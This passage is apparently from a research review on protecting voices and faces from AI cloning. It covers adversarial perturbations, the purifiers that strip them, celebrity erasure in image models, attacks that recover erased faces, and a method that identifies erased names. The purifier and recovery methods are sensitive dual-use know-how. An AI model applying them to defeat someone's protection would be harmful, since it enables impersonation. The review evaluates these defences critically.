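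Zhang and colleagues argue that methods such as AntiFake cannot withstand fine-tuning, but their own results are more favorable to it. AntiFake kept the average similarity below 0.25 on four of the five models and at 0.254 on the fifth. Clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings were more intelligible, though, with about half the words wrong on BERT-VITS2. That difference matters if a scammer needs a convincing voice but doesn't care whose it is. A person worried about their own voice gets much the same benefit from either tool.

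SafeSpeech did less well on a second dataset, with 18 speakers and shorter sentences. Clones from StyleTTS2 had an average similarity of 0.267, just above the threshold, and speech recognition got only 17 per cent of their words wrong.

SafeSpeech was designed to disrupt training, but it also disrupted zero-shot cloning. The similarity of clones from F5-TTS fell from 0.885 to 0.094. FishSpeech was the most resistant of the five models tested, scoring 0.301 on protected clips.

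The researchers also tried protecting speech in a room. A laptop picked up a volunteer's speech, sent it to a server and played the resulting noise through a loudspeaker, while a phone 50 centimetres away recorded the volunteer. The first noise took about 14 seconds to arrive. At 50 decibels in a quiet room, the noise stopped three models from cloning the voice successfully. Unlike altering one's own files, this method could protect someone from recordings that other people make, but everyone in the room has to listen to the noise.

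### Making the protection quieter and faster

AntiFake takes a while to run, and its output is noticeably noisy. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, addresses both problems with a model of human hearing. A loud sound masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, which is why a running tap drowns out a whisper. Xu's software splits the recording into short moments and narrow frequency bands, and calculates how loud a sound could be in each before a listener would notice it. The software lets the perturbation rise to that threshold where the original sound is inaudible, but allows only a small change where it is audible.

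After each step of the search, the software cuts back any change that goes over these limits. Earlier tools instead searched for a compromise between sound quality and protection, which took many more steps. Silence-the-Mimic took 80 steps and an average of 2.2 seconds per utterance on a data-centre graphics processor, while AntiFake's standard setting of 1,000 steps averaged about 45 seconds. When AntiFake was also limited to 80 steps, it took 3.5 seconds, so most of the time saved came from needing fewer steps.

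On an automatic rating scale from 1 to 5, where higher means less noisy, the protected recordings scored between 3.54 and 3.82, while those made with AntiFake's standard setting scored between 1.91 and 2.45. Protection varied with the cloning model. Three verifiers rejected between 94 and 99 per cent of clones from FreeVC, but only 43 to 68 per cent of those from TriAAN-VC. These figures are for cases where the software has a copy of the encoder the scammer will use.

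Xu also tested both tools on ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose encoder neither tool had access to. Verifiers rejected 71.5 per cent of the clones made from Silence-the-Mimic's recordings and 81.8 per cent of those made from AntiFake's. But AntiFake's recordings had an average quality rating of 2.30 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for Silence-the-Mimic's. People who publish their voice for a living might well prefer the weaker protection, because a recording that sounds bad drives listeners away immediately.

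### Purification

To purify a recording, software tries to recover something close to the original. Diffusion models are well suited to this. The software adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation's pattern, then uses a model trained on clean speech to remove both. Image generators turn noise into pictures in a similar way, but purification starts from a recording that still contains most of the speech.

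Adding too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, and adding too much wipes out the details that make a voice recognisable, so purified recordings of different people start to sound alike. Early purifiers came from research on speech recognition, where only the words matter, and often lost those details.

Fan and colleagues built PhonePuRe, a purifier that removes these protections from voice recordings. One diffusion model cleans the recording, and another restores the lost detail, guided by a transcript that shows when each speech sound occurs. This works because the protections mostly distort the speaker's identity and leave the words intact.

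The researchers took five sentences from each of 25 speakers and cloned them with six methods. They kept the 739 clones of unprotected recordings that at least one of two verifiers accepted as the real speaker, then repeated the cloning with protected and purified versions of the recordings. Besides AntiFake, they tested AttackVC, an early protection method from 2021, and VoiceGuard, from 2023. The table gives the share of clones that one of the verifiers accepted.

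| Protection | Not purified | Purified with AudioPure, an earlier tool | Purified with PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16.4% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 77.7% | 86.1% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.9% | 71.2% | 83.0% |

AudioPure, an existing tool, was not built to attack voice protections, yet it undid most of the effect of two of the three. Twenty listeners compared clones with genuine recordings and found clones from purified recordings more similar to the speaker than clones from protected ones, which supports the verification scores.

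### A purifier trained on other people's voices

PhonePuRe needs an accurate transcript, which can be hard to get from a heavily altered recording. In *VocalBridge*, Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala (2026) describe a purifier that doesn't need a transcript. They trained it on pairs of clean and protected versions of the same clip, so that it learned to turn the protected version into the clean one. None of the pairs came from the people whose voices it would later recover.

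Anyone with a copy of a protection tool can run it on public recordings of strangers to make pairs of unprotected and protected audio. Developers who release their tool for ordinary people to use therefore also let others make the data needed to train a purifier, a model that removes the protection.

The researchers tested five protections with six cloning tools and three verifiers. They measured how often purification led a verifier to accept a clone it had previously rejected. The best version of VocalBridge reversed 45.0 per cent of rejections for AttackVC, 35.6 per cent for POP, 32.8 per cent for GAN-ADV, 31.7 per cent for AntiFake and 28.9 per cent for SafeSpeech. PhonePuRe did better against AntiFake, at 39.4 per cent, but worse against the rest.

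These numbers measure something different from the much higher ones in the *De-AntiFake* table, because they leave out clones that verifiers accepted despite the protection. Clones of unprotected recordings can also fail verification, so a score of 100 per cent was not realistic.

The choice of verifier also made a large difference. ECAPA was the most accurate of the three on genuine recordings, with an error rate of 0.6 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for the least accurate. When recordings were protected with SafeSpeech, VocalBridge reversed only about 14 per cent of ECAPA's rejections for clones made with text-to-speech tools, and 18 per cent for clones made with tools that convert one person's speech into another's voice. SafeSpeech therefore still gave considerable protection when combined with a good verifier. It would give less protection to someone whose bank allows repeated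 attempts, since a scammer can generate many clips and needs only one to pass.

VocalBridge also worked against protections it had not been trained on. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues trained one version only on recordings altered by GAN-ADV, then used it on recordings altered by the other protections. Against POP, it did about as well as the version trained on all five. Against AntiFake, it did worse, reversing 32 per cent of rejections rather than 42 on one verifier, and 13 per cent rather than 22 on ECAPA.

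The study's listening test is weaker evidence because its 27 participants rated the sound quality of clones made from purified recordings, not whether the clones sounded like the right person. About three quarters of the ratings were average or better.

### Protections that adapt

A developer who knows about a purifier can try to design a perturbation that survives it. The software then searches for a d that still misleads the encoder after purification. Both research teams tested this, giving the protection software full access to their purifier.

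Strengthening the protection in this way helped little. Fan and colleagues tried it with AttackVC, and after purification with PhonePuRe, a verifier still accepted more than 80 per cent of the clones. In the corresponding VocalBridge test, a verifier accepted more than 75 per cent.

Each test covered a single cloning model, and the VocalBridge figure comes from the least accurate of its three verifiers. Purification involves many random steps, which makes it hard to calculate how a change to the input affects the output, so in the main test both teams did that calculation as if the purifier changed nothing. A search with a better method of calculation might find stronger perturbations. But a protector outside these tests would have a harder job, because they wouldn't know which purifier a scammer uses.

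### What ordinary noise removal can do

Protections seem to hold up better when the person trying to remove them uses general-purpose tools. In RVCBench, a comparison of 18 cloning models, Jin and colleagues tested four protections: Enkidu, POP, SafeSpeech and SPEC, the core technique within SafeSpeech. SafeSpeech and SPEC disrupted most of the models more than the other two did. They then cleaned the SPEC recordings with DEMUCS, a widely used program for removing background noise. This slightly reduced the distortion for some models, but the clones remained clearly worse than those made from unprotected recordings.

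Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they processed SafeSpeech recordings with DEMUCS and then fine-tuned a model on them. Speech recognition still got 57 per cent of the clone's words wrong, but similarity rose from 0.204 to 0.284, above the 0.25 that the researchers treat as a successful clone. Converting the files to MP3, as many websites and apps do automatically, raised it to 0.261. A voice at 0.28 is a poor imitation compared with the 0.604 from clean recordings, but the protection has so little margin that even these small rises crossed the threshold.

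Xu tested Silence-the-Mimic against four simple kinds of processing, such as reducing the sampling rate and filtering out some frequencies. A verifier still rejected at least 91 per cent of the clones. Xu did not test the method against a diffusion purifier, so its resistance to PhonePuRe or VocalBridge is unknown. The method's perturbations are quieter than AntiFake's, which might make them easier to mask with noise.

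Differences in training and design explain the gap between DEMUCS and VocalBridge. DEMUCS learned to remove traffic, hum and echo, and it can remove some of the voice's character along with them. VocalBridge learned from examples of the protections, and its developers designed it to keep the voice.

### Photographs

For photographs of faces, this line of research starts with Anti-DreamBooth (Van Le et al., 2023), which is meant to spoil fine-tuning with DreamBooth. The software fine-tunes a stand-in model on the person's photographs for a few steps, then adjusts the perturbation to increase that model's error. Repeating these steps adapts the perturbation to the model as it learns the face. A model fine-tuned on the altered photographs tends to produce distorted faces covered in blotchy patterns.

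*Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, a later method by Wang and colleagues, refines the goal by searching for perturbations that make the generated pictures unattractive as a whole and damage the face in particular.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, 2024) tested how well such perturbations last. The researchers processed protected pictures with off-the-shelf image software, fine-tuned a model on the results and asked people to compare its output with that of a model trained on unprotected pictures. Every protection they tried, including Anti-DreamBooth, lost much of its effect. They studied the imitation of artists' styles, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to faces. Viewers readily notice small errors in a familiar face, and processing that preserves a painter's style might still blur a likeness. But the perturbations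 work the same way in both cases, so those protecting faces probably have the same weakness.

*LightShed*, by Foerster and colleagues (2025), takes an approach close to VocalBridge's. A network learns from examples what a protection tool adds to pictures, estimates that pattern in a new picture and subtracts it. It can also detect whether a picture is protected, and did so with 99.98 per cent accuracy for Nightshade, a tool that artists use to disrupt training on their work. Someone collecting pictures on a large scale could therefore clean only the protected ones.

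Even without purification, Anti-DreamBooth's perturbations may not affect a model that simply takes one picture as input, because they exploit how DreamBooth learns.

### A published file cannot change

Hönig and colleagues object that, however good the perturbation, the person protecting a file has to act first. Once the file is public, other people can save copies whose protection nobody can update. Someone who wants to clone the voice or likeness can then wait for a better purifier or a new cloning model.

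If a voice actor protected her demo recordings with AntiFake in 2023, the protection might have held at the time, because existing purifiers damaged voices. Two years later PhonePuRe existed, and it would work on a copy saved in 2023. Replacing the files on her website with better-protected ones would not affect that copy, which would still be useful for cloning because her voice would have changed very little.

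AntiFake's developers expected to have to keep adapting the tool. Their university, WashU, quotes Zhang as saying that AI "remains vulnerable to adversarial perturbations", even if the engineering details have to change. He may be right that researchers will always be able to find a perturbation that misleads the models then in use, but a new perturbation protects only recordings that people have not yet published.

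Software companies also compete with attackers over security flaws, but they can send a patch to every customer. Protective perturbations can't be updated this way in copies that people have already published, so new purification methods can be used on those copies, while better perturbations protect only files published later.

### Raising the cost

Defenders of perturbations reply that a protection can be useful without being unbreakable, because it can still stop people who won't put much effort into getting around it. Most misuse of voice cloning may come from such people. A teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate is unlikely to train a purifier, and a scammer working through a long list of names may move on to the next person if a clip gives a bad clone.

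The tests with ordinary noise removal partly support this reply. DEMUCS is roughly what a moderately skilled user might try, and it left most of SPEC's protection intact. But no study has measured whether real scammers give up when a clone sounds wrong, and the results for OpenVoice and SeedVC suggest that many would only need to try a different model.

Removing protections also gets easier over time. Training a purifier takes expertise, but once somebody has trained one, others can use it. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues decided to share their code only with people whose requests they had reviewed, while Fan and colleagues published theirs. If the maker of a popular cloning program made a purifier a standard feature, casual users would get around protections without knowing it. The people being protected, however, have to process every new file.

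Making cloning more laborious does the least for people whom someone has a particular reason to imitate. An impersonator who wants to fake a finance director's instructions to transfer millions would find a few hours of extra work worthwhile. Fan and colleagues warn that perturbations could give people a "false sense of security", which is a real risk if protection persuades someone to publish recordings they would otherwise have kept private.

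### Old and unprotected recordings

All of these methods can protect only files that a person has not yet published. Most adults already have years of photographs and videos online, and cloning doesn't take much material. One clean clip from an old wedding video could be enough, even if the person in it has protected everything they have published since.

Research on voice protection mostly assumes that attackers have no unprotected recordings of the speaker. Zhang and colleagues suppose that an attacker who finds protected recordings cannot obtain unprotected ones. Fan and colleagues likewise limit the attacker to recordings that the speaker has already protected, as does Xu. This assumption is sensible for testing a perturbation, but it makes the results a best case for almost anyone whose voice is already online.

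SafeSpeech comes closest to testing whether protection works when a person's older, unprotected recordings are also available. The researchers trained one model on 108 protected clips of one speaker and 630 clean clips of four others. The model still could not clone the protected voice, with a similarity of 0.221, and the other four were unaffected. Because the clean clips came from other people, the test doesn't show what happens when a scammer mixes old, unprotected recordings of someone with new, protected ones. With a zero-shot model, the scammer could just use an old recording. Van Le and colleagues did test such mixtures with photographs, and Anti-DreamBooth's effect weakened as the share of unaltered pictures grew.

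As with training opt-outs, recordings made by other people are a problem here. Steve Moser, the sheriff's officer, could not alter a television interview before it was broadcast. He might not be able to protect his own voicemail greeting either, because people usually record greetings over the phone and have no chance to process the file. Playing protective noise through a loudspeaker at every press conference would protect some of these recordings, if reporters accepted it.

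Perturbations are therefore most useful to people who have published little and control what they publish next. A parent who has never posted a child's voice could protect the first clip, and a new voice actor could protect a demo. A film star with decades of unaltered public recordings would gain almost nothing.

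## Erasing known people from image models

When an image model has already learned a film star's face, its developer can use concept erasure, which changes the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen thing, in this case a person. Unlike a name filter on a website, the change stays in downloaded copies. Retraining the model without the person's pictures would be more thorough, but too expensive to repeat every time somebody objects.

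### How a name leads to a face

An image generator's text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, which the image network uses in its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, one grid of weights turns the word's vector into a key, which helps determine which parts of the picture the word affects. Another grid turns the vector into a value, which carries the information the word adds there. Together with the text encoder, these weights connect the name "Adam Driver" to the actor's face. A developer can break this connection in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or elsewhere in the image network.

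Gandikota and colleagues published an early method, ESD (erased stable diffusion), in 2023. It trains a copy of the model and uses the unchanged original as a guide. Let N₀ be the original network's noise prediction, c a prompt with the person's name and ∅ an empty prompt. The difference N₀(vₜ, t, c) − N₀(vₜ, t, ∅) is then what the name contributes. Generators normally exaggerate this difference so that the picture matches the prompt more closely, and ESD trains the copy to do the reverse. With N as the copy's prediction, training minimises

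‖N(vₜ, t, c) − [N₀(vₜ, t, ∅) − λ·(N₀(vₜ, t, c) − N₀(vₜ, t, ∅))]‖²

where λ sets how strongly the name now steers the picture away from the person. ESD needs no photographs, because the original model can supply the noisy pictures for training.

Many later methods steer the name towards a substitute, called an anchor, such as "a man". Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give the general form of this objective, in which a is the anchor and p is a prompt that should keep working as before:

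‖N(vₜ, t, c) − N₀(vₜ, t, a)‖² + ‖N(vₜ, t, p) − N₀(vₜ, t, p)‖²

The first term doesn't distinguish the person from the rest of the picture. Pictures of Barack Obama tend to include business suits and American flags, so erasing him can also make the model worse at generating those.

### Editing weights without training

UCE (unified concept editing), from 2024, edits the cross-attention weights directly. Let W be one of the grids that produce keys or values, e the vector of a name to erase, a the vector of its anchor and p the vector of a name to keep. UCE looks for a new grid W′ that minimises

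Σ‖W′e − Wa‖² + Σ‖W′p − Wp‖²

The first sum covers the names to erase and the second the names to keep. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer in one step:

W′ = (Σ Wa·eᵀ + Σ Wp·pᵀ) · (Σ e·eᵀ + Σ p·pᵀ)⁻¹

The formula requires enough different vectors for the inverse to exist. A simpler case shows what such an edit does. With one name to erase and no list of names to keep, the smallest change that sends the name to its anchor is

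W′ = W + (Wa − We)·eᵀ / (e·e)

Editing a model's weight matrix W to erase one person's name can also change the output for other names. If the erased name has vector e and another name has vector q, the edited matrix maps q to Wq plus a fraction (e·q)/(e·e) of the erased name's shift. When that fraction is 0.3, the other name's output moves 30 per cent as far as the erased name's. A list of names to keep prevents this for the people on it, but no developer can list everyone who shares a first name or a profession with the erased person.

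These side effects add up when a developer erases many people. MACE (mass concept erasure), which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, can erase up to 100 concepts. It first uses a closed-form edit to remove traces of each name from the other words in a prompt. It then trains a separate LoRA add-on for each person and merges them in a way that limits interference.

Users can also ask for a person without giving a name. Pham and colleagues took an unedited model and added random noise to the encoder's output for "a photo of a church". At a noise ratio of 0.3, an image classifier still ranked "church" among its top five guesses for 91 per cent of the pictures. An edit fitted to one exact phrase may therefore fail to block similar descriptions. They propose training on pairs that share a context, such as "Henry Cavill waving" and the same phrase with an anchor in place of his name. The shared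 word helps the training separate the man from the waving. Adding this step to existing methods roughly halved an automated score of how much of the erased celebrities remained.

### TEA and the text encoder

A more recent method breaks the connection earlier, before the image network receives the prompt. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain only the text encoder:

1. A language model writes ten prompts that name the celebrity and, for each one, five anchor prompts that describe a similar scene without the celebrity.
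2. The text encoder turns all these prompts into vectors.
3. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which vectors came from prompts with the name.
4. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the discriminator guesses wrong, while a penalty keeps the vectors of the anchor prompts close to their original values.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with the discriminator and the encoder taking turns, for two passes through the prompts.

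The image network knows nothing of the prompt except these vectors. If nothing in the vectors separates the two kinds of prompt, the network has to treat them alike. Farashah and colleagues turn this into a bound:

P(person appears | prompts with the name) ≤ P(person appears | anchor prompts) + g

Any classifier that sorts the vectors into two groups flags some share of the name prompts and some share of the anchor prompts. The term g is the largest difference between those two shares, ignoring the sign, across all possible classifiers. The first term on the right is close to zero because a prompt about an unnamed man rarely produces Adam Driver, so making g small makes the erasure work.

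The bound's reliability depends on how accurately g is estimated. TEA's discriminator has two layers, and a more powerful classifier might find a difference that it misses. The bound also covers only prompts like those in the training set, and someone trying to get around the erasure would look for others.

TEA adjusts the vectors of every word in a prompt, including words that have nothing to do with the person. This is necessary because the encoder mixes information between words, so in "Adam Driver waving" the vector for "waving" also contains some information about the actor. When Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on nudity and adjusted only the words that described it, 28.3 per cent of one set of adversarial prompts still produced nudity. Adjusting all the words reduced this to 1.2 per cent.

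Training takes about five seconds on one data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 40 minutes for ESD, so a company could handle an erasure request almost as soon as it arrived.

However, TEA leaves the image network unchanged, including what it has learned about the person's face. The text encoder is a separate component, as Farashah and colleagues show by moving encoders they had edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into another model, FLUX.1-dev, without further training. A user running the model locally could also put the original encoder back and generate the person's likeness again. TEA therefore suits a hosted service, where customers cannot replace components, much better than an open-weight release.

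### The celebrity benchmark

Farashah and colleagues measure erasure of people with a benchmark that came with MACE. They erase one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022. The single celebrity is Melania Trump. The group of five is Adam Driver, Adriana Lima, Amber Heard, Amy Adams and Andrew Garfield, and the group of ten adds Angelina Jolie, Anne Hathaway and three others.

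The edited model then generates 250 pictures of the erased people from five prompt templates, and 2,500 pictures of 100 other celebrities whom it should still know. Open-source recognition software, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, names the person in each picture. The benchmark counts only its first guess. If A is the share of erased people's pictures that the software still recognises, and B is the share for the other celebrities, the overall score is the harmonic mean

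2(1 − A)B / ((1 − A) + B)

A model that forgot everyone would score zero, as would one that forgot nobody.

With TEA, the software recognised erased people in fewer than 1 per cent of their pictures, whether the researchers had erased one, five or ten. It recognised the other 100 celebrities 89.8 per cent of the time in the original model, 89.7 per cent after one erasure and 82.6 per cent after ten. That seven-point loss is small, but a company that honoured requests from thousands of performers would be far outside the tested range. Farashah and colleagues also ran the celebrity test only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested newer models on nudity and, in one case, artists' styles.

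A competing method, GLoCE, did slightly better on the overall score for five and ten people. It adds a small module for each erased person and activates it only when the picture seems to be turning into that person, so other faces hardly change. But it left 5.2 per cent of the erased people's pictures recognisable, and it was easier to defeat than TEA. In one test, an attacker with full access to the weights searched for prompts that brought back the ten erased celebrities. The attack succeeded for 38 per cent of 50 pictures with GLoCE, compared with 4 per cent with TEA, 76 per cent with UCE and 92 per cent with ESD.

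The benchmark's software cannot recognise anyone in a picture without a face, so a method that makes the model draw a landscape, or somebody's back, gets the same credit as one that makes it draw a different person. Farashah and colleagues therefore also measured the share of pictures of erased people in which the software found a face. The share was between 66 and 74 per cent for ESD, so at least a quarter of its apparent successes contained no detectable face. It was never below 96.8 per cent for TEA, and it stayed above 98 per cent for UCE and GLoCE.

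A picture without a face may be a good result for the erased person. It is more of a problem for other users, who asked for a person and got nothing usable. It also makes methods harder to compare, because a general decline in a model's ability to draw people can be mistaken for the erasure of one person.

### Whether the face is gone or only its name

All these tests use words to request the person. A model could fail to respond to Taylor Swift's name and still be able to draw her face. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *TINA+* without using words.

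The probe relies on some image generators being deterministic, meaning that the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture. It works backwards from a picture of the erased person to starting noise that should produce that picture. It then gives this noise, with an empty prompt, to the model after the person has been erased from it, and recognition software checks whether the person appears.

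The researchers tested twelve erasure methods across nudity, artistic style, objects and celebrities, but used only two of them, ESD and STEREO, for celebrities. STEREO is a 2025 method that alternates between searching for ways around its own erasure and blocking them. The table gives the share of 50 pictures per celebrity in which the software recognised that person. UDA is the strongest of the five prompt-based attacks used for comparison.

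| Erased person | ESD, UDA | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, UDA | STEREO, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 98% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Elon Musk | 100% | 98% | 0% | 46% |
| Adam Lambert | 92% | 94% | 0% | 64% |

STEREO appeared to have erased Swift completely in every test that used words, but the probe recovered Swift's likeness almost every time. Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly cut the link between text and image and leave the model's visual knowledge in place.

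However, the probe starts from a picture of the target, so some of the likeness it recovers may come from that picture. The researchers tested this with an untrained network with random weights, which could not have learned Taylor Swift's face. With the earlier version of their probe, the network still produced pictures that the software recognised as Swift in 88 per cent of cases, because the starting noise had carried her picture through almost intact.

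Their solution uses a property of noisy pictures. In the mixture vₜ = αₜ·v₀ + σₜ·ε, the squared length of vₜ should on average be

αₜ²·‖v₀‖² + σₜ²·D

where D is the number of entries in the latent. In the untrained network, the reconstructed path fell far below this length. TINA+ penalises such paths, and it also skips the first tenth of the backward steps, where the calculation is least stable. With both changes, recovery of Swift from the untrained network fell from 88 per cent to zero.

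That removes one source of false results, but an untrained network is an easy control because it hasn't learned to draw any face. A trained image model can draw faces in general, and with suitable starting noise it may be able to draw somebody who wasn't in its training data. People who edit their own photographs with diffusion models already use a similar backward calculation to reconstruct them. A better control would be a fully trained model whose training data didn't include Swift, or a photograph of a person absent from the training data. Xiang and colleagues report neither. All their target pictures also came from the unedited model, so they tested the probe only on pictures the model could produce before editing.

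The results are therefore good evidence that a model can still draw these faces after ESD or STEREO is applied, but weaker evidence that it retains what it learned about Swift in particular. The probe poses little practical threat, because anyone who uses it already has the picture it reproduces.

### Teaching the model a different face

Much of the same team then built an erasure method to withstand the probe. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows Taylor Swift, and the other is a copy in which editing software has replaced her face with an invented person's but kept the pose, clothes and background.

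Suppose v₀ is the latent of Swift's picture and r is the latent of the edited one. The method adds noise to Swift's picture in the usual way and then calculates the noise prediction that would make the model arrive at r instead of v₀:

n = (vₜ − αₜ·r) / σₜ

Substituting vₜ = αₜ·v₀ + σₜ·ε gives

n = ε + (αₜ/σₜ)·(v₀ − r)

The target is the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. The model learns to treat the features that distinguish Swift from the invented woman as noise and remove them.

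Training applies this target twice, once with the picture's prompt and once with an empty prompt. A further term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to the original model's, to protect its general ability to produce images. Most of the effect comes from the empty prompt. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66 per cent of cases when the researchers erased it using only the pictures' prompts, and in 2 per cent when they used only the empty prompt.

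For Swift, training on 50 pairs reduced TINA+'s success rate to 6 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for STEREO and 96 per cent for ESD. Six prompt-based attacks succeeded in at most 8 per cent of cases, and the model's general image quality hardly changed. The researchers looked at all eight pictures counted as successes for three of those attacks and found that none resembled her. The recognition software had apparently misidentified them, so small differences between methods on such benchmarks may not be meaningful.

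These results support the claim that erasure can go beyond the name, but Swift is the only person in the test. The probe also looks for just the kind of path that VisualErase trains the model to avoid. A useful further test would be to run the probe on other celebrities after erasing Swift. If it still recovered them but not her, the method would have removed something specific to her face. If it failed for everyone, the training might only have made the backward calculation unreliable.

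### Erasure that comes undone by accident

People who download image models often fine-tune them on their own subjects. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied erasure persistence, which is how well an erasure survives this fine-tuning. They erased a concept, fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog and checked whether the concept had come back. The fine-tuning methods were DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, the last of which teaches a model a new subject by changing only a limited set of weights.

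Their main results concern the concept "gun". They also erased nudity and Van Gogh's style, but no identities, so the study gives only indirect evidence about faces. Each cell of the table gives the paper's basic recovery rate, then the rate under UDA, the prompt-searching attack, both as percentages.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
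|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 / 20 | 24 / 51 | 6 / 60 | 10 / 46 |
| UCE | 8 / 36 | 10 / 48 | 10 / 42 | 14 / 56 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 / 10 | 14 / 48 | 14 / 40 | 10 / 38 |
| ResAlign | 4 / 36 | 8 / 56 | 4 / 36 | 8 / 34 |
| SHACE | 0 / 10 | 6 / 16 | 2 / 18 | 2 / 22 |

Fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog raised ESD's basic recovery rate from 2 to 24 per cent. Co-Erasing, which uses pictures as well as words, had a perfect basic score before fine-tuning and lost it in all three cases. But under P4D, another attack that searches for prompts, recovery from ESD fell after fine-tuning, from 47 per cent to between 24 and 32.

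Erasure of a face might survive fine-tuning better or worse than erasure of a gun. People often fine-tune image models to add a person, and training on one face could disturb the weights that suppress another more than training on a dog would. Li and colleagues fine-tuned some models on a person, but the erased concept was the gun. After that fine-tuning, UDA recovered the gun in 18 per cent of cases with SHACE and 22 per cent with ResAlign.

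### ResAlign and SHACE

ResAlign, from 2025, prepares for fine-tuning by simulating it during erasure. If θ stands for the erased model's weights and F for the loss that a later user will minimise, the method approximates the result of that user's training as

θ* = the θ′ that minimises F(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2γ)

The second term keeps θ′ near its starting point, as a short round of fine-tuning would, and γ controls how far it can move. ResAlign then adjusts θ so that the unwanted concept stays suppressed at both θ and θ*. It uses calculus to find how θ affects θ* without retracing every step of the simulated training. The developers also vary the simulated fine-tuning so that the erasure doesn't depend on one set-up.

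SHACE (stable-head-aware concept erasure), Li and colleagues' own method, tries to store the erasure where fine-tuning won't undo it. Attention layers consist of several units called heads, which work in parallel. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects and measured how much each head's output changed. If U₀ holds the r main directions of a head's output at the start and U₁ holds those after some training, their similarity is

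‖U₀ᵀU₁‖² / r

This is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers also checked whether the output kept its strength.

Some heads barely changed, and when the researchers fine-tuned models after erasure, the output of these heads was closer to the original model's than that of other heads. An erasure stored there would probably not last, so SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure and makes its changes elsewhere. Its erasure objective has the same form as ESD's.

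Freezing heads clearly helps. With the same training but no freezing, the basic recovery rate rose from 0 to 34 per cent after DreamBooth, compared with 6 per cent for SHACE. It is less clear that the choice of heads matters for persistence. When Li and colleagues froze 30 heads, the basic rate after DreamBooth was only 4 per cent, whether they chose the heads at random or took the least stable. Fine-tuning raised the recovery rate under UDA by 8 percentage points with random heads, 10 with the least stable and 6 with the most stable. The most stable heads gave a much lower UDA rate mainly because they started lower, at 10 per cent before fine-tuning, against 34 per cent for random heads.

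Li and colleagues object that ResAlign depends on the kinds of fine-tuning its developers chose to simulate. SHACE also uses sample runs to select its heads, so they tested both on two fine-tuning methods that had not been used in that selection. After fine-tuning, UDA recovered the gun in 20 and 18 per cent of cases with SHACE, and in 48 per cent both times with ResAlign. Here too, much of the gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10 per cent for SHACE and 36 per cent for ResAlign.

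### Retraining on the person's photographs

An erased person can return by accident for users who have no interest in them. Someone who wants the person back can fine-tune the model on photographs of them, and no erasure method described here claims to prevent that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE and other methods that edit weights offer no general guarantee against it. Farashah and colleagues leave attackers who modify the weights out of their tests of TEA. The attacks in VisualErase's main experiments likewise leave the model's weights unchanged.

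Better erasure would not solve this problem, because users can fine-tune a model with DreamBooth to generate a face that was never in its training data. Even ideal erasure would leave Adam Driver no better protected than someone who was never in that data. To protect him further, a developer would have to stop users from adding new faces, which is a separate problem.

Users may not need to fine-tune if the model accepts reference pictures, because a photograph of Driver can supply the likeness that was erased from the weights. Users can also run a version from before the erasure on their own computers, if the developer published one. Erasing a person from Stable Diffusion 1.4 now would not change the copies people have downloaded since 2022.

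Erasure is still useful against casual requests. If OpenAI had erased Bryan Cranston from Sora's model, customers could not have evaded a name filter and obtained his likeness just by describing him. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, so nobody outside the company could have fine-tuned them or restored an earlier version. The model would have had no learned likeness of someone like Steve Moser to erase.

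### An edited model can reveal who asked

Some people would want their erasure requests kept confidential. For example, a woman whose former partner has made sexual deepfakes of her may not want to draw attention to them. But an edit to a published model can reveal whose likeness it targets.

The simple edit described earlier shows why. It changed W by (Wa − We)·eᵀ/(e·e), and if ΔW stands for that change, then

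ΔWᵀΔW = k·e·eᵀ

where k is a single number. The only direction left in this product is e, the vector of the erased name. Anyone who has both versions of the model can subtract one from the other, calculate the product and check which name's vector points in that direction.

Real edits affect many grids and may cover several people. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called TRACER that handles such cases. TRACER combines the changes from all the edited grids and selects, from a list of candidate words, the one that best explains the combined change. It then selects the word that best explains what remains, and repeats this step until no remaining candidate stands out. At that point it has an estimate of how many concepts the developer erased. TRACER doesn't need to know the erasure method or generate any pictures.

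Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a list of 1,000 object names. For models edited with UCE, it identified the exact set of erased objects every time, even when there were 20. For ESD, it identified the exact set every time with one or three erased objects and 94 per cent of the time with five. Each search took seconds. A more obvious method, which compares pictures from the two models for each candidate, found only 16 per cent of the erased objects when five had been erased with ESD, even though it was given the number of erased objects. TRACER also identified single objects erased with AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder as TEA does.

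The paper's motivating example is erased people, but its main tests use objects. Names may be harder to find, because there are far more of them and many overlap. The search can also find only names on the candidate list. Actors and politicians are easy to list, but a private person's name would probably be missing. That offers little protection to someone hiding from a particular person, who already knows which name to check. Deng and colleagues also point out that knowing who was erased lets an attacker concentrate on recovering those people's likenesses.

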